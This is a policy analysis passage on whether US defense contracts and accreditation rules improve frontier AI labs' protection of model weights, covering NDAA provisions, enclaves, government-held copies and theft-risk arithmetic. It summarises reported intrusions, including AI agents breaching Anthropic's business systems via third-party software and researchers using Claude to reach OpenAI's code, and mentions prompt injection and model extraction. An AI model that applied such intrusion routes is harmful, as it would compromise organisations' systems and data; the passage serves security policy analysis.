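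The department seems likely to favor speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, quote Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, in which he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They think Congress may have to be persistent to get a serious analysis of costs and benefits. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly, from several vendors.

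Section 1513 provides no money for contractors. The framework must include a plan that identifies "resource requirements and funding mechanisms", which might refer only to the department's own inspectors and staff, or might also allow the department to pay labs for part of the work. Without such payments, a lab would have to recover the cost through its prices.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules and required only a progress update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as future work and advised outside experts to look for chances to comment on it. The section also requires the department to consult industry and academia, which should improve the rules but will take time.

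CMMC began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal 2020, and the department finished the rules in the autumn of 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. If the AI framework took as long, labs would not have to comply until near the end of 2031. The department could move faster because it can add to an existing scheme. It could also write the requirements into individual agreements without waiting for a general rule, since Section 1513 allows action other than amending the procurement regulations.

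### Other parts of the 2026 act

Section 1512 concerns the department's own use of AI. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems and for the models used in national defense. The policy must address threats such as malicious code in saved model files, hidden instructions in the material a model reads, and "model extraction". In an extraction attack, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. This produces a rough copy without a break-in at the servers that hold the weights. A policy that limits suspicious use of the department's systems could therefore reduce extraction without making the weights any safer.

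The department also owed Congress a report by 31 August 2026 on how well its AI security worked, including any gaps and any new powers or money it needed. The report would be a natural place to ask for authority over labs' own systems, or for funds to help secure them. But most of its required contents concern the department's own practices and the software its staff use.

Under Section 1533, a team of defense officials must by June 2027 develop a standard way to assess AI models. Basumallik and colleagues report that the assessments will include FedRAMP security requirements, so the security portion would largely repeat checks designed to protect government data. The team has until January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. A very capable model used by a small classified unit might not count as major, even though its theft could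 matter more than the theft of a popular office assistant.

Section 6601, a provision for the intelligence agencies, deals with theft more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the head of the NSA to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Labs can ignore the guidance, but the NSA probably knows more than any private company about how states carry out such operations. The Defense Department could turn the NSA's advice into contract requirements when it writes the Section 1513 framework.

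### The 2027 act and the October Senate bill

In mid-October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the fiscal 2027 NDAA that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Congress was still working on the bill, so the provisions of both versions could change before a final vote.

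The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), includes a section on insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Their bill would give the Defense Department 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

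These companies would have to tell the department about their security practices and who can access their weights and training. They would also have to report suspected break-ins, theft or sabotage, and any case in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a vulnerability within seven days of finding that it was material.

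Unlike any current accreditation regime, the bill would regularly show the department how a lab controls access to its weights. The lab would not have to improve those controls, because the security guidance would be voluntary. But having to describe its protection every three months, and certify the description, would give it a reason to fix embarrassing weaknesses before each report. Officials could also compare suppliers and favor the better protected ones, which is hard while labs keep their security levels private.

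The $100 million threshold could exclude the companies the bill is about. All four labs would qualify if officials count the ceilings of the 2025 awards, but none would qualify on that award alone if they count committed money. Vincent lists eight companies with May 2026 agreements for classified networks. Those agreements may be worth more, but the government has not published their prices. A lab could also stay below the threshold by selling through a partner.

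In the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would establish guidance on insider threats and espionage for any contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI for the department, regardless of contract value. The guidance would identify the roles, models and training infrastructure that need extra protection, so it refers to a lab's development systems more explicitly than Section 1513 does. It would also cover vetting and monitoring of staff. But contractors would not have to adopt any of the measures, and the department would have until July 2028 to report to Congress on the results.

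The House's work on AI in the 2027 act began with the department's systems. An early subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department and a framework for quickly approving and installing new models. Faster approval would bring new models under Section 1513 sooner but leave less time to examine the seller.

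Only one of the Senate committee's proposals clearly offers contractors money for security. A summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee describes grants to help small businesses and "nontraditional contractors" pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. Nontraditional contractors are companies that have done little conventional defense work, so a frontier lab might qualify, although the grants seem designed for much smaller firms. The grants would pay for certification, but a lab would still have to buy any missing protection itself.

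The committee's bill also has a section on prototyping secure AI data centers. If the department paid a lab to build one and let the lab keep commercial models there, that would come much closer to funding the security of core weights. A prototype the military ran for its own models would protect only the government copies.

AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2026 that involve outside auditors. The value of an audit for weight security depends on whether the auditor tests the servers that hold the core weights and the controls on staff who can reach them. An audit of how a company reviews new models before release would reveal little about the risk of theft. If an audit did cover weight storage, the Defense Department could require a good result in its contracts without building its own inspection force. The commitments alone would not make a good result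 enforceable, as a contract could.

### How much leverage the department has

Vincent described the bill from Gillibrand and Banks as using the department's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes broader AI laws. A lab that wants defense sales would then have a commercial reason to prevent theft. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the 2026 act more generally in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, for provisions that could reshape how the department and the military services develop, deploy and secure AI.

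It is practical to do this through the defense budget because Congress has to pass an NDAA every year. The legal commentary site Lawfare noted that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had taken place in that bill. Basumallik and colleagues cite the fiscal 2019 act, which effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress can also use the yearly bill to strengthen a rule that turns out to be too weak.

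Defense rules can affect other markets too. Crowell & Moring expects Section 1513 to influence security standards for AI in general and perhaps to establish an unofficial industry standard. A bank that buys from the same lab could ask for the same protection as the military. The effect would be more direct for core weights than for most products, because many customers share one set of weights, and securing the main copy for the military also secures it for the others.

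The main objection is that the labs do not need the money. Suppose a lab values its defense profits at *P* and the other benefits of defense work, such as reputation and later sales, at *R*. A security rule would cost it *C*, including any slowdown in research, and the lab values the extra safety of its weights at *W*. It will accept the rule if

*P* + *R* + *W* > *C*.

If *W* exceeds *C*, the lab has reason to upgrade without a rule. The rule therefore adds security only when *C* is between *W* and *W* + *P* + *R*. The department can push a lab to spend more than it otherwise would, but only up to the value the lab places on having the department as a customer.

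Suppose that *W* is 50 million dollars, *P* is 20 million and *R* is 40 million. The lab would pay for a 40-million-dollar upgrade without a rule. A rule could get it to make a 100-million-dollar upgrade, but it would give up its defense work before paying 150 million. The department could still get the 150-million-dollar upgrade by contributing more than 40 million dollars. Combining the rule with a subsidy would let the government pay only for the part that the lab would otherwise refuse to cover.

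*P* seems tiny, judging by the money obligated under the 2025 awards, so most of the leverage has to come from *R*. *R* seems considerable, because the labs are willing to serve the government at a probable loss. The department could ask for better security in return.

But a lab can refuse the customer's terms, as Anthropic did in 2026. That dispute was about how the model could be used, which the company treated as a matter of principle. A lab might be more willing to accept security terms, especially if it already wanted better protection. It might also be less willing if strict rules slowed its research while a competitor without defense contracts kept its pace.

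Labs are more likely to comply as narrowly as possible. Contractors can already do this under CMMC, and labs could seek similar exceptions to the AI rules. They could argue that, because Section 1513 requires narrow tailoring, only the copy of the weights serving the military should have to meet the strict standard.

The department's needs also limit its leverage. It wants the newest models quickly and from several suppliers, so losing a leading lab over security would hurt it. Having several suppliers would help only if at least one good lab accepted the rules, because the department could then do without the others. If the leading labs all resisted, officials would probably relax the requirements or grant waivers. A law covering every frontier developer would avoid this problem, because a lab could not escape it by dropping the department as a customer.

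## Separate enclaves and company-wide upgrades

If a lab does its government work on separate systems, it can meet every accreditation rule without making its own models any more secure. How separate the systems are depends on where copies of a model go after training and which copies fall inside the accreditation's system boundary.

### Where the weights go

A frontier model exists in many copies. During training, thousands of chips each hold part of the model, and the software saves a full snapshot at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The snapshots and the finished weights go into the lab's storage. Researchers load copies to test the model, train it further or make smaller versions. The lab's staff use the model in their own work, often before release, and then the lab installs copies on the servers that answer paying customers. Some of those servers belong to cloud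 companies such as Amazon.

A lab can make a government version of its model by training the existing one a little further on military data. When it announced its defense award in July 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". If a lab does this training on its own machines, it has to bring the sensitive data there and follow the government's rules for it. If it does the work in a host's accredited environment, it only has to send a copy of the weights. Anthropic did not say which it would do.

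After the hand-over, the lab's work is mostly done. Claude Gov has a small monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

| Copy of the model | Who usually holds it | Inside a government system boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished model on the training cluster | The lab, on its own or rented machines | No |
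| Snapshots and finished weights in storage | The lab | No |
| Research copies and unreleased versions | The lab | No |
| Copies that serve commercial customers | The lab or a cloud company | Only if agencies use the same accredited service |
| Version in training on military data | The lab or a host | Yes, if the data is sensitive |
| Government copy | Amazon, Palantir or the government | Yes |

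For most sales, then, the accreditation boundary starts where the lab hands the model over to the government. The first three rows list what a foreign state would most like to steal, including models that nobody outside the lab has seen, and all three are outside that boundary. This is because the accreditation rules apply wherever government data goes, and the weights start at the lab and are then sent to the government.

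Agencies do not always use a special version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial model of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The boundary therefore depends on whether the service that runs the copy is accredited, and a commercial model can run inside it.

### Why contractors draw a small boundary

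Official guidance encourages contractors to separate government work from everything else. NIST's security requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI) apply to the parts of a company's systems that handle the information or protect the parts that do. Under the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024), a contractor sorts its equipment into categories before an assessment. A machine that cannot handle CUI and does nothing to protect it is out of scope. The contractor does not have to document such a machine but must be ready to justify leaving it out.

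The guide also repeats NIST's reason for allowing this, which is that isolating the information lets a company protect it and "avoid increasing the organization's security posture" beyond what its own business needs. This is sensible for a firm that makes aircraft brackets, since a thief would gain little from the rest of its network. But a frontier lab has its most valuable property on the rest of its network, and the same permission lets it leave that property outside the enclave.

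The separation can be physical, with no connection and staff carrying files across on a USB drive, or logical, with firewalls and similar tools blocking transfers between connected machines. Logical separation can be cheap because staff may not need a second computer. An ordinary laptop stays out of scope if it only displays the screen of a remote machine and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. A researcher could use the same laptop to write a report for the military on the remote machine and to train a commercial model, and the assessor would examine only the remote machine.

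An enclave can be very small. TrustedSec's *A Vault With No Treasure*, a consultancy's advice to subcontractors, suggests limiting the assessment to a single workstation with no network connection. Larger contractors can place one enclave inside another. The Department of Defense gives the example of a Level 3 enclave, which has tighter restrictions, inside a Level 2 one.

Ordinary contractors choose enclaves largely to save money and time. Washington Technology's *CMMC enforcement begins with mixed industry readiness* (2025) reports a survey by the compliance firm Redspin in which 68 percent of respondents had needed more than a year to prepare. About 26 percent had spent between $100,000 and $250,000, and 32 percent had spent more. These sums are negligible for a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a lab must have other reasons for choosing an enclave.

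Disruption is probably the main reason to build a separate enclave instead of upgrading the whole company. The Level 2 requirements include strict control over which programs run and who may log in where, which would slow down researchers who rewrite their software every day. A contractor also needs a new assessment after a significant change to the network or its boundary, such as an expansion or a merger. Frontier labs often add data centers, and xAI has merged with SpaceX. A small enclave that stays the same size avoids most of this disruption and reassessment, and its cost is easier to bill to a single contract.

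Nobody seems to have counted how many contractors rely on separate enclaves. In Summit 7's *Weekly CUI Hotline Q&A* (2026), a consultant wonders how many enclaves consist only of remote desktops and will have to grow. The remark implies that there are plenty, but it includes no figure. The Army has a program, NCODE, that supplies the enclave itself. BriefGlance's *Army's NCODE Program Taps Enclaves to Fortify Defense Cybersecurity* quotes a former Army official who describes it as a way for small businesses to meet the standard without securing their whole infrastructure. The program is better evidence that the department regards enclaves as normal than the consultant's remark is. But it concerns small firms, and a lab that sells through Palantir or Amazon has gone a step further by using an enclave that belongs to someone else.

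Outsiders check these boundaries less than the Department of Defense had planned. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended CMMC assessments by private assessors for a 60-day review, MeriTalk reported. The department describes the program as paused in its first phase, in which it may require only self-assessments. During the pause, a Level 2 contractor sets its own boundary and judges its own compliance. In a survey of 273 contractors by the security company Kiteworks just after the suspension, 62 percent said they were still putting in technical controls as planned. That is mildly encouraging, although contractors have an obvious reason to give a security vendor that answer.

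### Shared logins and devices

Even a small enclave usually depends on something outside it. Under the scoping guide, the assessment also covers whatever protects the enclave, such as monitoring software, remote-access services, security operations centers and the administrators of the company's whole network. If a lab lets staff enter the enclave with their normal company login, the login service has to meet the relevant requirements, and that service also protects the research systems. The same goes for the software that manages everyone's laptops.

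Of the ways government work could protect the core weights, an upgrade to the shared login service seems the most likely to happen by itself, because a company gains little from keeping that service weak for some of its users. The size of the benefit depends on how else a thief could get in. Suppose that over a year a lab faces a 4 percent chance of losing its weights through a stolen login, 3 percent through a supplier's software and 3 percent through an insider, or about 10 percent in all. If stronger logins halve the first risk, the total falls to about 8 percent. That cut of one fifth would be a good side effect of a requirement meant for something else. There is no benefit if the lab gives the enclave its own logins or already had the stronger ones.

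OpenAI's experience suggests caution. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours by combining a flaw in a forum with a weakness in the company's single sign-on, the service that lets one login open many systems. The team, from the company Hacktron, says it got into OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

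By then ChatGPT Enterprise had its FedRAMP authorization, and the military's version of ChatGPT had cleared IL5 and gone live a few weeks earlier. It is not public whether an assessor had examined the sign-on service. If so, the assessor either missed the weakness or accepted it. Otherwise, OpenAI had kept its government services separate from the login that protected its code. In either case, the two government approvals had not closed this route to the code. A lab's code repository contains its training methods, so the intrusion threatened secrets that the weights alone do not fully reveal.

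When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced tighter protection of its model weights, including requiring two people to authorize access to them and restricting which programs could run on staff computers. It attributed the upgrade to its own safety policy, because it could no longer rule out that the new model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The timing would also fit government work as the cause, since Amazon announced the FedRAMP High approval of two older Claude models the next day, and a company might prefer to credit its principles rather than a customer. But Anthropic's explanation is more believable, because the measures covered the core weights and the approval did not.

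### Suppliers and reused code

FedRAMP and the military's rules require a provider to check the software and suppliers behind an accredited service. If a lab builds its commercial service from the same components, it can use the results for both. A library that fails the government check should disappear from the commercial version too, at almost no extra cost to the lab.

But a lab also depends on many suppliers that have no part in the government service. In the spring of 2026, people gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a chain of such suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, attackers first compromised LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ used that to get into Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, and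 knowledge from the Mercor breach helped the intruders reach Mythos. The attackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes from Mercor, roughly the size of a frontier model's weights file. An assessor reviewing Claude in Amazon's government cloud would have had no reason to examine Mercor.

Labs could also reuse code written for government customers in their commercial systems. A model on a classified network has to run without contacting its developer, so the developer needs a package that contains every component and works on a network cut off from the internet. Knowing how to build such a package would also help a lab keep its own weights on isolated machines, which SL5 requires for storage. Anthropic evidently has some of this skill, since Claude Gov runs with no link back to the company.

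But differences between Claude Gov and the commercial Claude limit the reuse. The commercial version has safeguards that watch for harmful requests and may step in while a user is working. Anthropic relies on seeing that activity, which it can't do with an isolated package. Much of the hardening around Claude Gov also belongs to Amazon and Palantir, which have no duty to share it. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised to exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback" with the department so that the military could adopt AI faster. That promise did not include bringing security measures back to the company's own systems.

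### Briefings, habits and clauses

Information is easier than equipment to share across an enclave's boundary. If an intelligence agency tells a lab which of its engineers a foreign service has approached, or which security flaw that service often uses, the lab can act on the warning wherever its weights are. The 2025 agreements allowed the Defense Department to brief the labs on threats. Only cleared staff may read a classified warning, and nobody may enter its details into an ordinary monitoring system. Even so, one good tip could improve a lab's security more than a year of compliance work.

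It is less clear that a lab has to sell anything to get the tip. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, supports a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI, and thinks it would work only if the FBI's counterintelligence staff cooperated. Neither agency needs to be a lab's customer to do this. Anthropic informed federal officials after the October 2026 intrusion described below even though the Defense Department had cut ties with it, so the contact evidently survived the loss of the contracts.

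Habits are the hardest channel to measure. An engineer who spends a year locking away notes and questioning odd requests may keep doing so after returning to commercial work. But only a small part of a lab's staff works under such rules, and the rest have more influence on its culture. Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, which outsiders read in October, suggest that its staff had not adopted the caution of a classified project in everyday conversations. An employee who resigned in September had made a similar public complaint about the company's reliance on conventional commercial software.

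A clause covering the whole company would not depend on any of this, and the department has shown that it can add contract clauses quickly. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services, and within weeks it was pressing Anthropic to accept the terms or lose the department's business. He could have issued a similar order about how companies store model weights. The department instead used its bargaining power to negotiate how it could use the models, which mattered more to it than the risk of theft.

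Arnold argued for the other choice a month after the four awards. He said the leading labs still worked like commercial technology companies and quoted a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that called them "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". For the riskiest models, he wanted government-audited data centers and federal vetting of staff, and he wanted Washington to treat the expense as a joint investment. The labs had barely started work under the awards, so his judgment can't show whether the awards improved security. It does suggest that the earlier year or so of intelligence and defense sales had brought few security improvements that an outsider could notice, though his evidence was a single report.

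### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026, news broke that the startup Cathedral had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier to sell AI security tools. It ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's program for outside testers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) treats the case as a warning about the weaknesses of ordinary business software.

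The 12 hours Cathedral says it took to breach Anthropic's internal systems leave out several days it spent attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the commercial tools, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a *Washington Post* story. Anthropic confirmed that outsiders had entered a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems, but said they had not touched customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected tools until the vendors confirmed repairs.

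At the time of the break with the Defense Department, Anthropic had as good a set of approvals as any frontier lab, with FedRAMP High and IL4/5 for Claude and a Top Secret facility clearance. Those approvals covered a cloud service that Amazon runs and the company's fitness to handle classified work. Cathedral reached neither the service nor any classified work, so the intrusion does not mean the approvals were worthless. But Anthropic held all of them even though a small team could enter its business software in half a day. Any spillover from government work had either not reached that part of the company or not been enough to protect it.

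Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion is useful because Cathedral and Anthropic both have a stake in the dispute. Cathedral had recently signed security contracts with three federal agencies and raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to the bare minimum, but that does not fully answer Anthropic's accusations.

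The fact that the weights stayed out of reach is harder to interpret. The only evidence for it is Anthropic's statement, which Cathedral has apparently not contradicted. The failed attempts on Anthropic's software are modest evidence that the company protects its own software better than software it buys. But Cathedral was working under a testing program and says it limited what it touched, so nobody knows how far it could have gone. A foreign intelligence service would have worked more quietly and kept going for months.

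The stolen salaries, job offers and internal messages would also have helped such a service work out who had access to a model, who was unhappy and who might take money. Anthropic had already put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of its safeguards, so a list of likely recruits would help an attacker use the route the company is least able to block. A breach of business systems can therefore put the weights at risk even when no network connects the two.

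Cutting off access on the same day may be quick enough for personnel files, but a thief on a fast data-center link could copy the weights long before then. A lab therefore has to protect the weights with limits that work before anyone notices the intruder.

We can't tell from this case whether defense contracts had improved Anthropic's security, because we can't compare it with an Anthropic that never sold to the government. By October the military had also moved nearly all its classified work elsewhere. An anonymous senior official in the Trump administration told the newspaper he was shocked at how little time the intrusion had taken, and 凤凰网 reports that Cathedral's findings had circulated inside the government. If the officials who read them conclude that accreditors have been examining the wrong systems, the intrusion could improve the labs' security more than the approvals did.

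### One set of controls for everyone

Some developers might have no separate enclave. Suppose a lab runs its government and commercial services on the same platform, with one login system, one team monitoring the logs and one process for approving code changes. An assessor who examines the government service then examines the commercial one too. When the lab fixes a weakness, it fixes it for both groups of customers, and it saves the expense of running two systems. FedRAMP's new rules would also require the lab to keep its security evidence up to date automatically, so a temporary lapse in a safeguard would appear in the records.

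Google comes closest to this among the four labs. It has long sold FedRAMP High services from its ordinary American data centers, whereas Amazon built separate government regions. Google also designs much of its own hardware and security software. OpenAI has moved partway in the same direction by offering its models to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which businesses also buy. These services meet the condition in the fourth row of the table above, so a copy of the weights that earns commercial revenue is inside a government boundary.

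This spillover means that government purchases can protect more than the government's own copies, but it covers only the service. The training cluster, stored snapshots and unreleased models remain outside the boundary unless the lab keeps them on the same platform under the same controls. Even inside the boundary, FedRAMP would set no limit on how fast data can leave. The shared controls would help most against professional criminals, and the leading labs already have many of the measures that stop them.

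A company with a single platform might have paid to secure it even without a defense contract. Companies choose a single platform so they can sell to banks, hospitals and governments without building a system for each, and Google built its platform long before anyone bought Gemini for the military. Accreditation adds most when a lab has one platform and starts with poor security, because the assessor finds more to fix and the fixes apply to everything on the platform. This describes a younger developer in a hurry better than it describes Google.

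xAI could be such a case. Since the merger it belongs to SpaceX, which has launched military and intelligence satellites for years and handles classified information as a matter of routine. If SpaceX applied the discipline of that business to the machines that train and store Grok, decades of federal spending on space launch would have helped to secure a frontier model. SpaceX could as easily keep the rocket business and the AI business apart, as most contractors do with their classified work, and the estimates that put OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3 did not include xAI.

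## Government copies of the model as extra targets

When a lab sells its model to the military, someone usually has to install a copy of the weights on machines set aside for the government. This gives thieves one more place to steal the weights from. The contract makes the model safer overall only if the protection it funds at the lab outweighs that extra risk.

### How a model gets onto a classified network

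The most detailed public account of how the Defense Department receives and tests a model comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads the company's public-sector business, described the process in a written declaration, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August 2026 that the government had not rebutted it. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and the cloud company that will run the model then do their own security testing. They also give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise this evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

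Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the installed copy or read the department's prompts. The judge was considering whether Anthropic could sabotage military systems, and its lack of access was reassuring on that question. It is less reassuring about theft, because Anthropic would not see someone copying the weights from a government site and would depend on the host to notice and tell it.

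Nobody can update an installed copy of Claude the way they update ordinary software, so improving it means replacing it completely with a newly trained model. Each upgrade requires another delivery of a very large file, and the host has to erase the old file.

On an isolated network, someone may have to carry the weights in by hand. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories could share it. In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Keating (2026) reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model.

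*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes that passage and another, in which Keating writes that Venado first served a wide range of research and moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the machine, and said only that it had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". If Keating's dates are right, the weights of one of OpenAI's best models were on a government computer for about three months before that computer was isolated on a classified network. The laboratory presumably guarded the machine well then, but it has not published how it protected the weights.

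### Who holds the files

A company can store an encrypted file without being able to read it. Custody of the weights therefore depends on who has the encryption keys and who administers the machines that run the model. The labs and the department have published almost nothing about either.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes OpenAI working more closely with the installed model than Anthropic did. On the department's classified networks, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. The agreement also rules out running them on "edge devices", machines in the field such as drones. OpenAI presents this as a barrier to autonomous weapons, but it also helps prevent theft, because an enemy who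 captured a device running the model would get its weights too.

OpenAI may therefore notice trouble that Anthropic could not see. But its staff and updates also give attackers more ways in. A foreign service could recruit a cleared engineer or tamper with an update on its way to the classified network. OpenAI's statement does not reveal who holds the weights. It does not name the cloud's owner or the holder of the keys, and OpenAI could run the safety software without controlling the storage.

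Even less is public about the other two labs. Google Cloud offers a version that runs without any outside connection, and the government has approved it for Secret and Top Secret work. Google could install Gemini on this equipment, and the classified deal it signed in April 2026 may rely on the equipment, but the terms are secret. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network contracts of the labs other than OpenAI. The Google and xAI documents it already had contain no section on oversight of the system.

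| Installation | Where the model runs | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on classified networks | Systems of the department or its contractors | The host holds a copy that Anthropic cannot reach |
| OpenAI's models on the department's classified networks | A cloud that OpenAI has not named | Not public |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory's own supercomputer | The laboratory has the files, but it is not public who controls the keys |
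| Gemini and Grok on classified networks | Not public | Not public |

The arrangements probably vary even among one company's sales. Vincent reported that the department's suppliers, installation methods and security levels differ between workspaces.

The department has a reason to want its own copy of a model's weights. In August 2025 it published guidance for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI programs. According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the department wants the rights to modify and upgrade its AI systems with or without the original contractor's help. Retraining a model normally requires its weights, so to use such rights on a frontier model, the department would need a copy it could open and alter. That would reduce its dependence on one supplier, but more people would be able to read the weights.

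Custody also matters when a contract ends. On 5 March 2026 the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Anthropic can't erase the installed models remotely, and no public record shows whether the department and its contractors deleted the weights and any backups or only stopped using them. A forgotten backup would be an attractive target because nobody would be watching it.

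### Copies for government testing

The government also receives models it has not bought. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, tests them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that the office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the dangerous request.

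Some of these tests may create no extra copy, because a lab can let officials send questions to a special version on its own servers. But the agreements also support testing in classified environments. If such an environment has no outside connection, the model must run inside it, which requires a copy of the weights there. NIST does not say who holds the weights during a test or what happens to them afterward. According to *Anthropic’s US gov’t lawsuit says federal action “unprecedented and unlawful”* (2026), Anthropic claimed in its lawsuit that in 2024 it became the first frontier lab to have a model evaluated with the Energy Department in a Top Secret environment.

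The NSA examines unreleased models as well. Citing the news site Axios, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) describes the agency's oversight as working like "a secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A model that might break encryption would be among the most valuable things a foreign intelligence service could steal. It is not public whether the NSA receives the weights or only access to the models.

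A test copy of an unreleased model is more valuable than most of the copies the military buys, which can be many months old by the time officials approve them. But testers may need it only briefly, which lowers the risk of loss if they delete it afterward. If a site had a 2 percent chance of losing a model over a year, spread evenly, a copy kept for two weeks would face a risk of less than 0.1 percent. Some of this risk would exist without defense purchases, because CAISI's agreements are separate from them and the office could test a lab that had no military customers.

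### What a second copy does to the risk

Suppose that over some period the lab has a chance *p*₁ of losing its weights and the government site has a chance *p*₂ of losing its copy. If the two thefts are independent, so that one happening makes the other neither more nor less likely, both copies stay safe with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). The chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

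Suppose, for illustration, that the lab's copy has a 10 percent chance of being stolen and the government's copy has an independent 2 percent chance. The probability that both copies stay safe is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2 percent, so the chance of losing at least one is 11.8 percent. If the contract does nothing for the lab's own security, it raises the risk of theft from 10 percent to 11.8 percent.

To lower the total risk, the contract must make the lab safer by more than enough to offset the second site. The lab's own risk has to fall below

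(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (1 − *p*₂),

which here is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2 percent. That is a cut of nearly a fifth. The stronger company-wide logins in the earlier example, which halved a 4 percent risk of theft through a stolen login, would be just enough to cancel out the second site. The formula also shows that if the government site is as easy to rob as the lab, no improvement at the lab can make up for it.

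Each additional government site makes it harder for the lab to lower the total risk. OpenAI's models run in at least three government settings: the department's GenAI.mil portal, its classified networks and Los Alamos. If each had a 2 percent risk and the lab had a 10 percent risk, the total would be 15.3 percent. The lab would have to cut its own risk to below 4.4 percent to bring the total under 10 percent.

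These percentages are made up, and nobody has published real ones for a lab or a government site. Independence is also unrealistic, since the same foreign service might attack both places and the same engineer or supplier might have access to both. This makes little difference in the two-copy example, though. The total would range from 10 percent, if a theft at the government site only ever happened alongside one at the lab, to 12 percent, if the two never happened together.

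A bigger problem is that the contract may change *p*₁ in ways unrelated to security spending. A lab that starts working on military targeting becomes more interesting to foreign intelligence services, which might assign more people to it. They might instead shift some effort from the lab to the government site, making the lab a little safer. The formula does not capture either effect unless someone adjusts the numbers.

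### Versions that refuse less

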